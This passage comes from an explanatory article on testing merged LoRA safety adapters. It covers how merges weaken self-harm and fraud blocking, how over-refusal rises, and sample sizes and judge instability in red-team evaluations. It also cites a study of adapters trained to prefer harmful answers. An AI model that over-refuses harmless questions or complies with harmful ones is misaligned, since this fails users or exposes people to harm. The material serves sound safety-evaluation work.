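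| One joint adapter | 6 | 7 | 10 | 9 | 20 | 8 |

The own-category loss is 0 points on violence, 2 on fraud and 9 on self-harm. Reporting only the average, which is under 4 points, would hide that the self-harm adapter lets through almost three times as many harmful requests in the set as it did alone.

In the tests of adapter pairs, adding the violence adapter raises the self-harm figure only from 5 to 6, while adding the fraud adapter raises it to 13. The company should therefore look at how the fraud adapter behaves on self-harm prompts.

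The joint adapter lets through only 7 per cent of self-harm requests, so one adapter can evidently learn these categories together. This suggests that the merge causes the problem. If the joint adapter had also let through 14 per cent, the self-harm and fraud examples might conflict with each other, and a different merge rule might not help.

Over-refusal rises by 11 points, from 4 to 15 per cent, when the three adapters are used together. Individually, they raise it by 3, 2 and 2 points, a total of 7. Their small effects may combine to make the model refuse harmless questions that it would still answer with any one adapter.

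The full set of adapters lets through 63 of the 300 prompts for unlisted harms, or 21 per cent. Suppose the tester runs those 63 through each adapter alone, and 18 of them are blocked by at least one adapter. Combining the adapters caused those 18 misses. The other 45, or 15 per cent of the 300, are a coverage gap because no adapter blocks them even alone.

### Failures that one score hides

An adapter can improve a model's main score and still break one of its features. Jha's *guard-lora-t1c-mlp* describes a LoRA for the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard. On ExpGuard's 2,275 test items, the adapter raised recall from 71.5 to 79.3 per cent and left the false-alarm rate almost unchanged, at about 8.6 per cent. But the original model had labelled 122 items "controversial", and the adapted one never used that label. The training data labelled items only as safe or unsafe, so the adapter learned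 to use only those two labels. If a company ran Qwen3Guard in loose mode, which treats controversial inputs as safe, the setting would stop working without warning.

Testers would see this immediately if they counted every label in each row. For adapters that write replies, testers should also check what the replies contain, because none of the harm rates will change if the merged model still refuses self-harm requests but no longer offers a helpline.

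### Which combinations to test

With n adapters, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs and 2ⁿ − 1 subsets that contain at least one adapter:

| Adapters | Pairs | Subsets |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 7 | 21 | 127 |
| 15 | 105 | 32,767 |

With 15 categories, the test table has 18 columns. At 300 prompts per column, each row takes 5,400 responses, so testing every subset of adapters would take about 177 million responses. A table with only the base model, each single adapter, each pair, the full set and the joint control has 123 rows and takes about 664,000.

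Most of this work is unnecessary for detectors that run in parallel. The company can run each detector once, store its verdicts, and calculate the result for any subset afterwards, including how false alarms accumulate as the set grows. Merged adapters have to be run again for every combination.

The best order for testing merged adapters depends on what the company will release. If every customer gets all the adapters, the company should test the full set first and use smaller combinations mainly to find the cause of a failure. A quick way to do this is to remove one adapter at a time from the full set, which takes 15 runs for 15 adapters, compared with 105 for all the pairs. If customers choose their own adapters, the company should start with the subsets they use most.

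*Palette* found that related domains affect each other more than distant ones, so fraud and privacy would be a sensible pair to test early. Self-harm and violence would be another if one team wants sympathetic replies and the other wants curt refusals.

Software testers also deal with settings that interact. According to NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, one or two factors cause most software failures, and progressively fewer failures involve three or more. Testers can therefore use a covering array, a short list of configurations that includes every combination of any two settings, or any three, and so on. For the company's three adapters, four configurations cover every on/off combination of any two: no adapters, violence with self-harm, violence with fraud, and self-harm with fraud. With more settings, testers can cover all the pairs with a much smaller share of the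 possible configurations. *FairSense* (2025), a paper on the long-term fairness of machine-learning systems, notes that 12 configurations can cover all the pairs among ten on/off settings, which have 1,024 combinations.

Merged adapters may not behave like ordinary software settings, though. *TestifAI* (2026), which tests neural networks under combined disturbances, points out that covering arrays rely on the assumption that most failures involve only a few factors. In the earlier example with seven merged adapters, the fraud adapter failed only under the combined residuals of all six others, so every smaller subset would pass that test. Tang and colleagues also warn that three adapters can conflict even when every pair looks safe. A company therefore has to test the full set, even if it skips many of the pairs.

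### How many prompts each column needs

Suppose the full set blocks all 300 prompts in a column. If a share p of such prompts would normally get through, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This chance is 5 per cent when p is about 1 per cent. A perfect score on 300 prompts therefore still allows a harm rate of about 1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. For n prompts without a failure, the upper limit is

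1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives 299 as the exact number of prompts needed for a perfect score to put a 1 per cent upper limit on the harm rate, and credits the underlying statistics to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Public test sets often have far fewer prompts per category. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) counts between 22 and 100 in each HarmBench category. A perfect score on 22 prompts is still consistent with a harm rate of almost 13 per cent.

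The formula assumes that the prompts are independent, so 300 rewordings of ten requests provide much less evidence than 300 different requests. Most test sets are also too small to rule out rare harms. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 prompts, all of them blocked.

Kaur argues that more effective attacks help more than longer lists of prompts. Suppose an attack campaign would succeed against 90 per cent of unsafe systems but only 10 per cent of safe ones. One failed campaign is then as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 ordinary prompts with no harmful response, when the concern is a harm rate of 0.1 per cent. Those success rates are illustrative, but the comparison is a reason for a company to include some determined attacks when it tests the full set of adapters.

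Own-category loss is harder to measure than a single rate because it is the difference between two rates. Using the same prompts in both rows helps because the tester can then use McNemar's test, which counts only the prompts whose outcome changed. In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, one model refused 48 of 100 harmless prompts as plain text and 55 when a blank image was added. With the image, it refused 13 prompts it had answered as plain text and answered 6 it had refused. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in six. Another model went from 4 refusals to 13, with 10 new refusals and one new answer, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 1 per cent of the time.

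In the invented table, the self-harm loss is 27 extra misses out of 300, which is too many to be chance. The fraud loss is only six extra misses, so it might be noise, depending on how many prompts changed in each direction.

Published comparisons can have the same problem. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) examined a claim that reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 reduced both harmful answers and over-refusal. The public results, from 250 XSTest prompts and 313 StrongREJECT prompts, weren't enough to establish the claim, which held up only because OpenAI had also used larger internal datasets.

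Some test results can change between runs even when the adapters stay the same. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) ran 876 harmful prompts through four small language models, using 20 combinations of random seed and temperature, which controls how random the responses are. Depending on the model, 18 to 28 per cent of the prompts switched at least once between refusal, partial answer and full answer. Even at a temperature of zero, 5 to 12 per cent switched, partly because the judge classified responses inconsistently. Instability was also much worse for some harms. On Llama 3.1, 89 per cent of copyright prompts were unstable, compared with none of the 15 self-harm prompts.

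Larsen recommends one response per prompt at a temperature of zero, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones. The company could also run one row of its table twice to see how much the results vary. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) calculates the sample size needed for a similar problem. If 5 per cent of verdicts change between identical runs, a tester needs about 185 items to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an additional change of 5 percentage points, and 477 items to detect one of 3 points.

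Testing many pairs also produces false positives. Seven adapters form 21 pairs, and in each pair the tester checks whether either adapter has become worse at handling its own harm category, which makes 42 checks. If each check has a 5 per cent risk of a false positive, the tester should expect about two. The company should retest any suspicious pair on new prompts before changing an adapter.

### Can cheaper measurements replace the tests?

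Researchers have tried to predict bad merges from weights or activations, which would avoid generating and judging so many responses. None of them measured own-category loss on a set of safety adapters, but their studies show which measurements are worth considering.

Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, use a score based only on weights:

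c · √(I/K)

Here K is the number of models in the merge, c is the merge strength, and I is the average variance of the models' updates at each position in the weights. The score is high when the models make large, different changes. Of 22 merges of fully fine-tuned models, seven did far worse than the base model. The score flagged five of those seven and none of the 15 harmless merges. Of 14 predictions made in advance, 12 were correct.

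Measures of how often the updates have opposite signs predicted merge quality in the wrong direction. The overall size of the updates separated good merges from bad about as well as their variance did, so the variance score may mostly detect models that have moved too far from the base model.

In this study, "harmless" means only that the merged model kept general abilities such as maths and reasoning. Two of the harmless merges include a model listed as "Guard", presumably Llama Guard, but the tests don't show whether it could still detect harm. Lee and colleagues recommend separate safety tests for merged models.

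Activations may predict the loss from merging better than weights do. In *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026) merged all 28 pairs of eight models fine-tuned for ordinary language tasks. Four measures of conflict between the weights did not correlate significantly with the loss from merging, but the distance between the models' final-layer activations on the same inputs did for four of the five merge rules. Calculating that distance took only five examples per task. Across their larger merges, the choice of tasks mattered much more than the choice of merge rule.

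Even a measurement designed to capture interference can mislead. In *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (August 2026), Zhu merged six LoRAs on a 1.5-billion-parameter model at 1.5 times their normal strength, one each for maths, code, instruction following, safety, summarisation and translation. Zhu's interference reading measures how far the merged model's next-word probabilities are from a prediction that adds up the adapters' separate effects, relative to the size of those effects. The code score runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

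| Merge rule | Interference reading | Code score | Distance in activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIES | 0.93 | 0.84 | 26.7 |
| Trimming only | 0.77 | 0.73 | 31.2 |
| Plain addition | 0.64 | 0.42 | 38.1 |
| DARE | 0.67 | 0.18 | 44.7 |

A company that chose the merge rule with the lowest reading would pick plain addition, which had half the code score of TIES, the rule with the highest reading. Much of the difference between readings arose because Zhu calculated a separate prediction for each rule. When all four rules shared one prediction, their readings differed by at most 0.015, although their code scores were as far apart as before. The ranking wasn't reversed on a 7-billion-parameter model, but all four rules still had nearly the same reading in the setting where merging did the most damage.

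Zhu also tried to repair the merged models by removing the part of their activations that the sum of the separate effects didn't account for. This didn't restore performance, but reducing the merge strength helped. The damage apparently came from too large a total change, much as when Liu and colleagues added seven image adapters at full strength.

The last column of the table was more useful. It measures how far the merged model's activations are from those of the model with a single adapter. Within one layer, this distance is the disturbance caused by the other adapters' off-target residuals. In the settings where merging did the most damage, the distance ranked the merge rules correctly, or nearly correctly, at both model sizes. But Zhu makes no claims about safety behaviour, so it is unclear whether the same distance would predict a rise in harmful answers.

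Weight geometry might help a company check an adapter before merging it. In *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, Paul (2026) trained 38 LoRAs for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, some on good answers and others to prefer harmful or unhelpful ones. A classifier used the size, shape and direction of each adapter's weight update to score how far it had drifted from the healthy adapters.

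Across 24 adapters, this score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with harmful compliance, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Most of the correlation came from the difference between healthy and drifted adapters, so the score is little help in judging how harmful a drifted adapter is. Among the eight adapters trained to prefer harmful answers, the size of the update had a rank correlation of about 0.99 with harmful compliance. This result was exploratory, and a buyer wouldn't normally know in advance which kind of bad training an adapter had received.

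The classifier failed on every adapter that Paul built by a different method, rating each one healthier than the drifted adapters it was trained to detect. Those adapters also made the model write gibberish. A small guard model classified 99 per cent of it as unsafe, while GPT-4o rated none of it harmful. A company therefore needs to check that answers make sense before counting how many are unsafe. Otherwise, a broken merge could look very dangerous or perfectly safe, depending on which model judges it.

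Paul tested each adapter alone and didn't include any with mixed training objectives, so the study doesn't show whether geometry can predict how two good safety adapters will combine. To investigate this, the company could run each adapter on the other teams' prompts and measure how much it changes the activations. This takes only one run per adapter, and the results would suggest which pairs to put first in the behavioural tests.
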